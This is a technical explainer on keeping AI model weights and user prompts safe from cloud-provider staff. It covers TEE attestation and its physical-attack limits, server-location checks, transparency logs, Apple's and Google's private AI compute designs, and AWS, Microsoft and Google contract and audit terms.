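Intel (2026) described the limits of memory protection in an April technical paper. The paper lists full protection against software attacks, covering confidentiality, integrity and the replay of old data. It lists partial confidentiality and no replay protection against physical attacks. "Partial" means that the encryption hides data from someone who sees the encrypted memory once, but not from someone who watches it change. Customers who read only that memory is "encrypted" could easily miss these limits.

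Intel can't fix the problem by updating existing processors, according to Chuang and colleagues. Its older SGX for personal computers protected memory more strongly, but only up to 512 MB. On servers, Intel gave up some of that protection to cover up to 1 TB. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs the larger capacity, so returning to the older design isn't an option for AI.

New hardware that resists physical attacks is some way off. In *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, Amir (2026) reported in November on such protection for AMD's Versal line of adaptable chips, but confidential VMs run on a different product, AMD's EPYC processors. The Ritual developer describes research into open TEE hardware with signing keys that probing would tend to destroy, and expects it to take years.

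### Why the location of the server matters

Physical attacks make diversion more dangerous because an attacker can use a signing key from any suitable Intel server. A dishonest network engineer at a cloud provider could buy a used server, extract its key at home, and then divert the developer's key service to that server, without anyone bringing a suspicious device into the data center.

The developer can stop this by checking which machine answered, or at least whose machine it was. Chuang and colleagues recommend both checks. The strictest version accepts only processors on an approved list. Intel's quotes identify the processor, so the developer could detect a key stolen from another server. This works well for a developer who rents the same servers for years, but much less well for a customer who gets a different machine every day. It is impossible on the AMD machines that enclaive examined,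 because AWS masks the identifiers.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues propose a way to check location without a list of processors. Their Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) links a TDX quote to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. Each TPM has a permanent key, and DCEA assumes that the provider issues certificates for the TPMs in its own buildings. The customer then has two signatures, one traceable to Intel and the other to the provider.

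Two valid signatures aren't enough, because they could come from different computers. An attacker might run the confidential VM on a server at home and forward every TPM request to an honest server in the cloud. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack. Their strongest design, for bare-metal servers, prevents it like this:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the host software, including the hypervisor and the program that acts as the VM's virtual TPM. It records the results in the physical TPM.
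2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved state. The physical TPM signs a statement about this key.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its TDX report.
4. The customer sends a nonce and gets back a TDX quote and a TPM quote. It checks both signatures, the nonce, the hash of the key, and whether the boot measurements in the two quotes agree.

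If the attacker forwards requests to another server, that server's virtual TPM signs with a different key, and the hash doesn't match. If the attacker alters the program that provides the virtual TPM, the measurements change and the signing key stops working. The provider's certificate for the TPM identifies the machine, which the boot measurements can't do alone because two servers with the same software produce the same values.

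The paper includes a proof that DCEA is as secure as an imaginary TEE that always reports its location correctly, in the sense that no outside observer can tell the two apart, even when an attacker controls all the host software. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware and that nobody can forge hardware signatures. TEE.fail casts doubt on the second assumption, because an attacker with a stolen Intel key could forge the TDX half of the evidence. The customer would then depend on the TPM half alone.

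Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud's bare-metal TDX servers and report that it adds little delay. They also describe a version for ordinary confidential VMs, where the provider runs the virtual TPM. That version is weaker because the link between the hardware report and the virtual TPM depends on the provider running its systems properly. Neither version works with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks registers for measurements taken after launch, or with paravisors such as Azure's, where the hardware report and the virtual TPM cover different software.

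DCEA treats the provider's buildings as trusted. Rezabek and colleagues assume that operators may control the host software and may work with dishonest administrators, but that nobody at the provider attacks the hardware. They argue that such an attack would put the provider's reputation and revenue at risk, but that risk deters only a provider that expects to get caught, and KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace. Even a perfect DCEA result shows only that the weights are in, for example, a Google data center, so the customer must still trust the technicians who can reach the server.

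### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel is developing a simpler statement about who controls a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed record that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. It contains the platform's identifier, the owner's name (preferably a web domain) and the record's validity dates. The customer compares the identifier with the one in the TDX quote and, if they match, knows who claims to own the server.

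The cloud provider, or another party acting for the owner, signs these records rather than Intel, and customers have to decide whose signatures to accept. A provider's endorsement therefore helps against an outsider, or against an employee with a server at home who can't get an endorsement signed, but it adds nothing if the provider itself is dishonest.

A record can also remain valid after the facts it states have changed. Intel's tool for creating records sets a default lifetime of five years, and the draft includes no way to revoke individual records. If a provider sold a server after two years, the buyer could have a machine with a valid endorsement for three more. Bronk and colleagues recommend that the operator reset the platform when it changes hands, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old record useless. They also advise providers to use shorter lifetimes.

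POE was still at an early stage in the second half of 2026. The July document is a draft that expires in January 2027. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, an undated forum post, the Intel moderator Benny_Intel announced the first release of the tool, which could extract identifiers from quotes and certificates. Making the signed records is a later step. The Ritual developer expected providers to wait until Intel includes the endorsement in the quote, and knew of no AMD equivalent. *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsements that would work across TEEs from different makers.

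A provider's employee could install a modified hypervisor on a server with a valid endorsement and use it to spy on the confidential VM. DCEA would detect the modified hypervisor on a bare-metal server, so Rezabek and colleagues suggest using both POE and DCEA.

A group of blockchain projects has tried a third method, also called Proof of Cloud, in which people visit a provider and confirm that it holds particular processors. Customers then don't have to rely on the provider's signature alone. But somebody has to check every processor, which would be slow for a site with tens of thousands of servers.

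### Does trusting the data center defeat the purpose?

Providers sell confidential computing as protection from the provider. If it works only in a building that the provider guards, customers may wonder what they have gained. A reader of the Ritual post raised this objection, asking whether its message was that TEEs don't work and everyone should just trust Google, Azure and AWS. The author replied that the recent physical attacks require physical access to the machine, which strangers don't have at a hyperscaler, but conceded that governments with power over the provider remain a threat.

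The objection holds if the provider, as a company, acts against its customer. Its managers can send a technician to the server with a device, and the customer could not detect this with TDX or DCEA. Chuang and colleagues likewise advise users of TEEs to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

Running without a TEE is worse, because an administrator with enough access can copy a VM's memory by typing a command, and can do it to hundreds of servers in an afternoon. With a TEE whose software flaws have been fixed, an attacker has to get a device into a guarded building, fit it to the right server while other staff are around, and retrieve the data. The equipment is cheap, so the main obstacle is the number of people who might notice or refuse. DDRop requires both physical access to the hardware and control of the server's software, which different people usually have at a large provider,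 though one person may have both at a small one.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's firmware before leaving for Apple in 2025, has defended the technology similarly. In a remark quoted in the Ritual post, Glaze rejects the idea of removing the host from the circle of trust, since no security layer has ever been perfect. The aim is to make "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". A provider that ordered its staff to steal from customers would also risk exposure by a whistleblower.

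This is a good argument for using TEEs, but it holds only if physical work is the easiest way left to get in. *Mior* and *SKYFALL* show that at times it hasn't been. An unexamined paravisor, an unexamined firmware image or a key stolen from a privately owned server could also offer an easy way in. A developer who wants the full benefit should require the chipmaker's latest fixes, refuse firmware whose measurement has changed without explanation, and release keys only to processors on an approved list. The provider can supply the processors' identifiers when the contract starts, and has to tell the developer whenever it replaces a processor.

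## Public logs of software and hardware

The developer's key service can refuse firmware whose measurement has changed, but that doesn't help if the approved version already had a back door. A customer who has only a hash knows that "something with this digest is running" (Imamura 2026, *Attestable Audit*), but has to trust whoever supplied the hash for everything else about the software.

Customers are better off if the provider publishes the software. If it publishes the binary, the finished program that the server runs, anyone can compute its hash and analyze what it does. Source code is much easier to read, but outsiders need to confirm that it compiles to a binary with the same hash. Ordinary builds of the same source often produce different hashes, because the tools insert timestamps or order files differently, and changing a single byte changes the hash. A reproducible build removes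 these differences, so everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file.

A provider could still publish a harmless version for everyone and give one customer the reference value of an altered version, perhaps under a court order. A transparency log makes this hard to hide.

### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public list that the provider can add to, but whose existing entries it can't remove or change without detection. For server software, each entry holds the measurement of one release. The provider arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, which condenses the whole list into one hash. With eight entries, it hashes each entry to get H1 to H8, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes again:

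- H12 = hash(H1 ‖ H2), and likewise H34, H56 and H78
- H1234 = hash(H12 ‖ H34), and likewise H5678
- root = hash(H1234 ‖ H5678)

The provider signs the root. Changing any entry would change it.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For the third entry, the provider sends H4, H12 and H5678. The customer hashes the entry to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H5678 to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. To fake a proof, the provider would need other hashes that lead to the same root, and nobody knows how to find such hashes when the hash function is good.

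These proofs stay small because doubling the log adds only one hash to each. A tree with 20 levels of pairing has room for 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of about a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Google's *log details* for a set of Android app packages show about 1.8 million entries. A proof for that log needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, while the hashes of all its entries would take up more than 57 MB.

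A consistency proof shows that the provider has only added to the log. Suppose the log had four entries and the root H1234 when the customer last looked, and it now has eight entries. The provider sends H5678, and the customer checks that hash(H1234 ‖ H5678) equals the new root. If the provider had since rewritten the second entry, the check would fail. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* tells phone owners that they can skip this check because third parties perform it continually.

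The third parties help only if they see the same log as the customer. A provider could keep two logs, one for the public and one for the customer it wants to deceive, and each would pass every check on its own. The customer can detect this by comparing its signed root with one that someone else received.

Suppose a court orders a provider to run a special software version that copies one customer's memory, and the customer's key service requires an inclusion proof before it releases the key. The provider can get the key only by adding that version to the log, which leaves a permanent public record. The log doesn't prevent the copying, so someone still has to notice the odd entry and ask what it is. A log also doesn't help against a flaw in the version that everyone gets, because that version is in the log and its hash matches.

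### Apple's original design

Apple built a transparency log into Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. PCC started in 2024 on Apple's own chips and in its own data centers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design, which is meant to keep Apple's staff from accessing user data, even during an outage. The servers have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging.

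Each user's device enforces the log:

1. Apple adds the measurements of each software release to the log.
2. A server sends the device an attestation of its software and a public key.
3. The device checks that the measurements match a release in the log. It encrypts the request only for servers that pass.
4. Apple publishes the binaries within 90 days of the log entry, or once the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner.

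An Apple software release can handle user data for up to 90 days before outsiders can examine it. Apple could not later substitute a harmless binary for the one it ran, because the substitute's hash would not match the log.

Apple gives researchers a Virtual Research Environment, which runs PCC software on a Mac. According to SecurityWeek, Apple also released the source code of several components, including the ones that check attestations and filter the servers' logs. It offered $50,000 to $1 million for flaws that compromise the system's privacy or security.

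### A flaw that an outside researcher found

In 2026, Apple paid $150,000 for one such flaw, CVE-2026-20685. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security firm Sentry, describes how Sentry researcher Drinor found the flaw using the research environment. When a PCC server starts, its first program downloads bundles of software and unpacks them with full administrative privileges. The program did not check the file names inside a bundle, so a malicious bundle could write files outside its own folder. Drinor used this to redirect the server's telemetry, including telemetry about inference, to a machine Drinor controlled.

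Two safeguards might have stopped the attack. Apple's published source code included a function for validating the configuration of these bundles, but the function was empty. The program could also check a bundle's hash, but that check was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out.

The flaw seems moderately serious. GCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) rates its severity 6.5 out of 10. According to Apple's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), PCC release 5E290.3 fixes the flaw, which may allow an attacker "in a privileged network position" to leak sensitive information. An outsider would struggle to get such a position, but some of a data center's operators probably have one.

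A device checking the log would have accepted the flawed software, because it was Apple's official release. Only somebody who read the code or experimented with it could find the fault, just as NCC had to look inside Google's Confidential Space to find the empty AppArmor folder. The discovery is good evidence that publishing software attracts capable people to examine it, at least when the owner pays well for results, but it doesn't show how many similar faults remain.

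### Why Apple also hires auditors

A software log can't show whether someone tampered with a server before it reached the data center, so Apple's 2024 design adds physical checks. Staff take high-resolution images of a server's components at the factory, then seal the server and activate a tamper switch. When it arrives at the data center, several Apple teams compare data from independent sources while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys, and users' devices reject any server without a valid certificate.

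A user's device can check the certificate but not whether the staff examined the images carefully. For that, Apple commissions a SOC 3 report on the provisioning system. The auditors examine how Apple prepares the servers, keeps verifying them and protects the information on them, but give no opinion on Apple's AI services. Apple issues a new report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months, so this evidence is more recent than most. But a SOC 3 report doesn't show how many servers the auditors checked or what exceptions they found.

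### Apple as Google's customer

In June 2026, Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute would also run on Google Cloud servers with Nvidia GPUs. Apple is the customer for these servers and has to check another company's claims about staff access. Most customers can't negotiate for the evidence that Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes.

The servers use Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential mode, like those rented by the developer in the earlier example. That developer verifies only what runs inside the confidential VM and treats the host software as untrusted, while Apple says it also verifies the firmware and the host's operating system. An operator who installs a modified hypervisor to attack the VM from outside would change the host's measurements, so checking them closes much of the gap that attacks like *Mior* exploit. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil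 and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google built an open-source host stack for this purpose, so that outsiders can inspect it. In a June conference talk, Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, described attestation of both the host and the VM (*Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers*, Converge Digest, 2026).

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. Chuang and colleagues recommend a similar list of approved processors. If devices reject any machine missing from the ledger, a signing key extracted from a used server would be useless for attacking PCC. Apple's announcement doesn't specify who makes the entries, whether devices check them or whether outsiders can read them.

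For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. Someone who extracted an Intel key could forge evidence that relied on Intel's signature alone, but would also have to defeat the second root, such as Google's Titan security chip, when both are required.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* concludes that compromising Intel, Nvidia or Google alone would not be enough to break the chain. This is probably right for Intel and Nvidia, but less certain for Google, which makes Titan and controls the building. If a component relied on Intel and Titan, Google could sign false Titan evidence and send a technician to extract the Intel key with a device on the memory bus. The hardware ledger would not reveal this, because the server would still be a genuine part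 of the fleet.

Apple's design also hides who sent each request and prevents anyone from steering a particular person's requests to a particular server, so Google would have to tamper with many servers to have a good chance of reaching one chosen user. This helps protect prompts but does little to protect a developer's model weights, because any server or small group of servers that runs the model holds a full copy of them.

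InfoQ also quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that it couldn't make of Apple. Google could not comply by quietly changing the software, because Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. But an order to attach a device to a server wouldn't involve Apple or the software log.

### What Apple had delivered

Apple described the deployment in June as a preview that would gain its full set of protections over the summer. Apple also still ran PCC on its own chips. The table compares Apple's plans with the public evidence.

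| Part of the design | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs for PCC on Google Cloud | Nvidia said in June that they were in use |
| Open-source host stack | Google said in June that the companies had built it, without saying where to find the code |
| Ledger of Google Cloud hardware | Apple said in June that it maintained one |
| All binaries open to inspection | Promised in June |
| Research tools and access to live test servers | Promised in June |
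| Security guide covering Google Cloud | Promised for later in 2026 |
| SOC 3 report covering the expansion | The newest report listed in July ended on 30 April, before the expansion |

The statement about the GPUs comes from a post by NVIDIA. The *Change record* (2026) of ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, dates a large expansion of the security guide to 7 July and a further change to 14 August. The guide's July contents list included pages on topics from speech synthesis to the log's protocol, but none with Google Cloud in the title. It isn't clear whether Apple had delivered the binaries, the research tools or the updated guide by December.

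Without the binaries, outsiders can't repeat for Google's servers what Drinor did for Apple's. Apple presumably sees much more than it publishes, so it may have good reason to trust the deployment, but everyone else relies on Apple's word. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say the work will benefit all Google Cloud customers, but they don't say whether or when customers other than Apple will be able to rent a server with the open-source host stack.

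### Google's ledger for Private AI Compute

Google started with less transparency in Private AI Compute, its service for mobile devices. Google says in its November 2025 technical brief that it publishes hashes of the server programs in a ledger before those programs handle any traffic. An auditor who later receives a program from Google can check that its hash matches the one in the ledger. But the public can't examine a program from its hash alone.

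The ledger also did little to constrain Google as a company. Google could have had Borg Prime approve a server running an unlisted program without any change appearing in the ledger. NCC Group (2025) included the log in its review but reported that its coverage of the log was limited.

In the same brief, Google said that it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence from both the device and the server. The experts could then confirm that the servers ran only programs endorsed for the service. Google also promised to make more code and binaries open to inspection and to pay researchers for finding vulnerabilities.

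*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Google had published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. If a device checks the public record itself, Google can no longer access prompts by secretly approving an altered server, because the device would refuse to connect. That would fix the main weakness of the first version. How much outsiders can learn from the record still depends on whether they can get the programs whose hashes it contains.

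These checks will matter more once Google's Private AI Compute begins storing records of past sessions. The service has so far erased everything at the end of a task. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a plan to keep these records in encrypted form, with the keys only on the user's devices. Servers will decrypt the records temporarily when a model needs them, so an altered server could leak months of context along with the latest prompt.

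### Certifying software without publishing it

Providers may object that their software is proprietary and that publishing it would help competitors and attackers. Apple partly addresses this by publishing binaries of everything but source code only for selected components. The open-source host stack suggests that Google will go further for a customer as important as Apple, but smaller customers can't count on either level of disclosure.

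Imamura, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, proposed another answer in October 2026. The provider keeps its code private but certifies that the code has particular properties. Researchers have pursued this idea since at least 2004, but earlier methods generally required somebody to inspect the code or a list of approved configurations. In Imamura's version, programs inside TEEs do the inspecting:

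1. The provider gives its source code to a build program in a TEE. The program compiles the code, and the hardware signs a report that contains the hash of the source, the hash of the build settings and the measurement of the finished software.
2. The provider gives the same source to an audit program in a TEE. This program runs tests, and the hardware signs a report with the same two hashes, the test settings and the results.
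3. The provider's server attests to the software it is running, as usual.
4. The customer checks all the signatures. It also checks that the two reports contain the same hashes and that the server's measurement matches the one in the build report.

If everything matches, the server is running software built from the code that produced those test results. A provider that submits harmless code for the audit and runs something else will fail the last step. The customer never sees the code but must be able to inspect the build and audit programs. If those were secret too, the customer would again have to trust a hash without evidence about the code behind it.

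Imamura's first step comes from work on "attestable builds" by Hugenroth and colleagues (2025). This step can also replace a reproducible build, because the hardware provides evidence linking the software to its source code. Providers whose builds produce a slightly different file every time could use it without changing their tools.

The certificate gives only as much assurance as the tests behind it. Fuzzing feeds a program many unusual inputs, and a passing result shows only that none of those inputs caused a failure. It could easily miss a back door that opens only for a secret password. A mathematical proof gives much stronger assurance, and the audit program can check a proof that the provider keeps private. In principle, AWS could let customers confirm its proof about the Nitro Isolation Engine this way without releasing the proof, but customers would still need trustworthy evidence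 that their server runs the engine.

Providers could also run many audits and show customers only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify the tests they require. The certificates don't cover libraries that the server loads separately while running. They also need replacing if the chipmaker revokes the security version under which the hardware signed them.

So far, Imamura has demonstrated only a small part of the system. The prototype checks the syntax of Python scripts and scans them with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes, then produces a signed report of the results. A hypervisor is far larger than these scripts, and testing the claim that no operator can read a customer's memory is much harder than finding the mistakes Bandit looks for.

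The method also has the same physical weaknesses as TEEs. Someone who extracts a signing key, as in the TEE.fail attack, could forge a certificate for code that nobody audited. Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the build and audit programs, and suggests cloud providers for the role because they guard their buildings well. That makes sense when a software company wants to certify an application. But if the software is the cloud provider's own hypervisor or firmware, the provider has a motive to cheat and access to the machines, so a different company should host the programs.

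## Contractual promises and audit rights

Apple could negotiate with Google for evidence that most customers never get. Other customers start with the provider's standard contract, which may include a promise about staff access, a right to check it, or both. A promise alone gives little protection against secret copying, because customers can't sue over a breach they don't know about.

### What AWS promises

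AWS's Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, covers customers who haven't negotiated their own terms. AWS promises in it not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. This allows an engineer to open a customer's file when a repair requires it. The same clause requires AWS to tell the customer about legal orders, where the law allows, but not about repairs. AWS goes further on its operator-access page, where it says its operations never require access to customers' data without their knowledge and authorization.

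The promise for EC2 servers is much stronger. Section 96 of AWS's Service Terms (May 2026 version) states that AWS personnel have no access to content on Nitro-based EC2 instances and no "technical means or APIs" for reading, copying or changing it. AWS added this promise in 2023, when it released NCC's review of Nitro, and explained in a statement reposted by Global Security Mag that these controls are fundamental to the system. The section also includes the claims about logging and authorization that NCC reviewed, and it has no exception for maintenance or court orders.

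Section 96 covers EC2 instances that run on Nitro and the encrypted EBS disks attached to them. Read literally, it doesn't cover an encrypted disk once the customer has detached it. It also doesn't mention the key management service, Lambda, EKS or Wickr, although AWS's operator-access page makes the same claim about all four. The strong promise therefore covers a developer's weights while they are on a Nitro EC2 instance, but only the general promise covers them in S3.

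The Service Terms contain other limits that AI developers could easily miss:

- Names, tags and permissions attached to resources don't count as the customer's content. A developer shouldn't put the code name of an unreleased model in a tag.
- AWS may keep and use some content to improve its services unless the customer opts out. For example, this applies to files that the malware protection in GuardDuty, a security service, identifies as harmful.
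- AWS advises customers not to process sensitive data on services that are still in preview.

AWS also promises not to use customers' content or individual usage data to compete with their products. This matters to AI developers because Amazon builds models too.

Other documents cover legal orders in more detail. In an older data-processing addendum held by the Danish parliament, AWS promises to try to redirect a government's demand to the customer, and to notify the customer so that they can go to court. For its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS also promises to challenge requests that conflict with EU law and, if it loses, to disclose only the minimum. But if a court forbids AWS to mention the order, the customer can't find out whether AWS kept these promises.

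Claims outside the contract have less legal weight. The Customer Agreement replaces earlier representations, and AWS isn't bound by additional terms in customers' security questionnaires. AWS can also change the agreement by posting a new version, with immediate effect. AWS gives 90 days' notice before weakening its service-level agreements, but the agreement requires no similar notice for changes to its promises on staff access. A developer with valuable weights should negotiate to have section 96 written into a contract that AWS can't change on its own.

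### What a customer could recover

Section 96 states no remedy, so the customer would have to rely on the Customer Agreement. In that agreement, AWS provides its services "as is" and disclaims all warranties, including any that content will be secure. AWS could argue that this disclaimer also covers the Nitro clause. The customer could reply that the Service Terms prevail where the two documents conflict, and that a specific statement about staff access would be pointless if a general disclaimer cancelled it. The customer probably has the better argument, but might not recover much money even if it won.

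Suppose a developer spent $500 million on a model and pays AWS $2 million a month for the servers that run it. An AWS operator copies the weights, and the developer can prove it. AWS's liability is capped at the fees for those services over the previous 12 months, which in this case is $24 million. The agreement also excludes lost profits, indirect losses and the value of the customer's content, which make up most of the damage, so the developer might recover little more than the cost of its investigation. These limits don't apply where the law forbids them, and many legal systems forbid them for fraud or deliberate wrongdoing.

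The developer could also end the contract if AWS didn't fix a serious breach within 30 days of notice. This is a weak remedy, since customers can already close their accounts at any time, and AWS could hardly prove it had deleted every copy. AWS doesn't refund Capacity Blocks, which reserve GPUs for machine learning. The developer can't withhold other fees during the dispute either, because the agreement doesn't let customers deduct claims from payments.

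The Nitro clause is still worth having because it is an unqualified statement of fact from AWS. If managers published the clause while knowing of a back door, they would expose the company to accusations of fraud as well as breach of contract. But losing customers would probably hurt AWS more than paying damages.

Microsoft and Google promise in their standard data-protection terms to limit staff access to customer data, whereas the Nitro clause rules it out. Microsoft's addendum has said for several years that its staff have no standing access to customer data in its core online services, and that any access they need is for a limited time. Google's addendum restricts access to employees and contractors who strictly need it to carry out the customer's instructions. Both companies' standard terms also generally limit damages to about a year's fees.

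### How an audit clause works

AWS's audit clause mostly limits customers to the reports that AWS already commissions. The German software company itemis quotes an older version, in which AWS commissions an outside audit at least once a year and offers customers the report. Customers agree to exercise any audit right they have by instructing AWS to carry out that audit. They can ask to change the instruction, and can end the contract if AWS refuses. A sample clause in Law Insider, a contract database, also requires customers to request the report in writing.

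Google's terms leave more room for a separate audit. Under a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Additional Business Terms for Reviews and Audits*, the customer sends a request, and both sides agree on the audit's start date, scope and duration, and on security and confidentiality. Google may charge a fee based on its reasonable costs. Google's standard addendum also lets it object to an auditor who is unqualified, not independent or a competitor.

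Microsoft's addendum lets customers request an additional audit if Microsoft's existing reports can't reasonably satisfy their legal audit requirements. The customer pays for an independent, accredited firm to do the audit and for the time Microsoft spends on it. If the firm finds a serious failure to comply, Microsoft must correct it promptly.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
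| What the customer gets first | AWS's own audit report | Existing audit reports | Existing audit reports |
| Who performs a further audit | Auditors chosen by AWS, unless AWS agrees otherwise | Independent accredited firm | Customer or an independent auditor |
| Who sets the scope | AWS | Both sides, in advance | Both sides, in advance |
| Who pays | AWS, for its regular audit | Customer, including Microsoft's time | Customer pays its auditor, and Google may charge its costs |

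None of these clauses allows a surprise inspection. Because the scope is agreed in advance, a provider can also resist questions about its administrative systems and has time to prepare the evidence. AWS lets customers run their own performance benchmarks, but its agreement forbids reverse engineering its services except where the law protects that right. EC2 customers also waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers.

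### Why a data center visit shows so little

Providers have good reasons to restrict inspections. Many customers share the same buildings, networks and administrative systems, so an auditor with free access to an operator's console could see other customers' information. A visitor with a few minutes at a server could also attach a device like the one in the DDRop attack. If a provider had a million customers and one in a thousand sent a team for a week each year, about 19 teams would be on its premises at any time.

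An auditor who visits a data center can check locks, cameras, visitor records and the destruction of old disks. But the main question is who can send commands to the servers, which an operator can do from another continent. The auditor can't answer that by looking at the servers. The evidence is in access lists, software and logs, which the auditor can examine from an office.

A customer who can choose what an audit covers should ask for evidence about the running system. One useful test uses a server that holds no sensitive data. The customer asks the provider to move or restart it at a known time, then requests every log entry about it. If the move or restart is missing, the log is incomplete. The auditor could also watch an operator try to read a marked file in the server's memory, and ask for the full list of accounts that can install software in the layers beneath the server. Clean results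 would count as evidence, but they wouldn't rule out a hidden access route, because the provider still generates the logs and chooses the operator.

### Audit rights under EU law

Article 28(3)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some customers audit rights by law. It applies when one company processes personal data for another, as a cloud provider does when a customer's files contain names or messages. The contract must require the provider to supply all information needed to show compliance, and to "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections", by the customer or an auditor it appoints. Like ISO 27018, the right covers personal data in prompts but generally not model weights.

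The GDPR also lets providers use approved certifications as part of their evidence. The EU's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad allow customers to consider certifications when deciding on an audit, but let the customer choose the auditor. AWS incorporates those clauses into its Service Terms, and they prevail over conflicting terms. A customer therefore has a fair argument that AWS can't insist on its own annual audit forever. If AWS refuses, ending the contract may be the only practical response for a customer with little bargaining power.

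Financial firms have stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 30(3)(e) covers technology services that support a critical or important function, such as a bank's payment system. The contract must give the bank, its appointed auditor and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. They can also take copies of relevant documents on site, and the provider can't use other terms or internal policies to obstruct these rights. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance. This is sensible for shared systems, but it also lets providers propose a report instead of an inspection.

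A 2024 European Commission regulation lets firms use certificates and the provider's audit reports, but they must not rely on these alone over time for critical or important functions. They must check that the reports cover the key systems and controls, and that the auditors tested whether the controls worked. They must also keep the right to ask for a wider scope and to carry out their own audits. The regulation allows pooled audits, in which several firms examine a provider together.

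Older contracts may still refer to the European Banking Authority's 2019 outsourcing guidelines, which the authority replaced in September 2026. The new guidelines cover services other than information technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), while DORA governs cloud contracts.

AI developers aren't financial firms, so they don't get these rights themselves. A developer that sells a model to banks may still benefit indirectly, because the banks may insist on audit rights that extend to the developer's cloud provider.

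### Pooled audits by banks

European financial firms have pooled their audits through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG). BrightTALK's *Pooled audits*, which introduces a talk by participants from Commerzbank, explains that members agree on a scope, a method and a way to share the cost, so the provider faces fewer overlapping inspections. A group also has more bargaining power than one bank and can afford more specialized auditors.

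In IT Auditor's *Pooled audits on cloud service providers* (2020), auditors describe their pooled audits of two cloud providers in 2018 and 2019. Urbas (2021), in *Earning customer trust through a pandemic*, says that Google's annual pooled audit with the CCAG for 2020 was carried out entirely remotely, and that no other cloud provider completed one that way that year.

Most evidence about administrative access is outside the server rooms, so the remote format was less of a limitation than it might seem. A bigger limitation is that remote auditors depend on what the provider's staff choose to show on a shared screen. NCC's consultants worked this way in some of their reviews for Google. The group's findings go to its members and the provider, not the public. An AI developer outside the group can learn that an audit took place, but not how many days it took or whether the auditors found improper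 access. It could still ask the provider whether the audit covered GPU servers and their management controllers.

### The Dutch government and Microsoft

In 2018 the Dutch government's office for managing large software vendors went further than most customers by commissioning a consultancy, Privacy Company, to examine the diagnostic data that Office programs sent to Microsoft. The consultants recorded traffic leaving test computers and questioned Microsoft about it. They learned that Microsoft collected between 23,000 and 25,000 types of events and that 20 to 30 engineering teams worked with the data. In 2019 the government used the findings to negotiate tighter limits on Microsoft's use of the data and stronger audit rights.

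The traffic was direct evidence because it started on computers the government controlled. Once the data reached Microsoft, the consultants could no longer observe it, so they had to rely on Microsoft's account of which teams used it. A developer who rents servers is worse off, because the weights are on the provider's machines from the start and an operator who copies them sends nothing through the developer's network. The Dutch case still shows that a large customer can get answers and better terms by presenting its own measurements.

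### Regulators with direct powers

Regulators can demand evidence that ordinary customers cannot. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical technology providers under DORA on 18 November 2025, starting from banks' records of their technology contracts. The 19 companies PwC Legal lists include the European subsidiaries through which AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft contract with customers there, and data-center firms such as Equinix, but no specialized GPU clouds.

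A lead overseer can request information from these providers, investigate and inspect them, and issue recommendations. A provider that withholds information or blocks an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total. A provider may reject a recommendation if it explains why. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer must disclose this publicly, and national regulators can ultimately make banks stop using the service.

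The overseer's reach outside the EU is more limited. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list included some EU subsidiaries. Under DORA, inspectors can visit premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the country's authorities don't object. This matters for staff access because the engineers who design and update a hyperscaler's systems may work for its American parent company.

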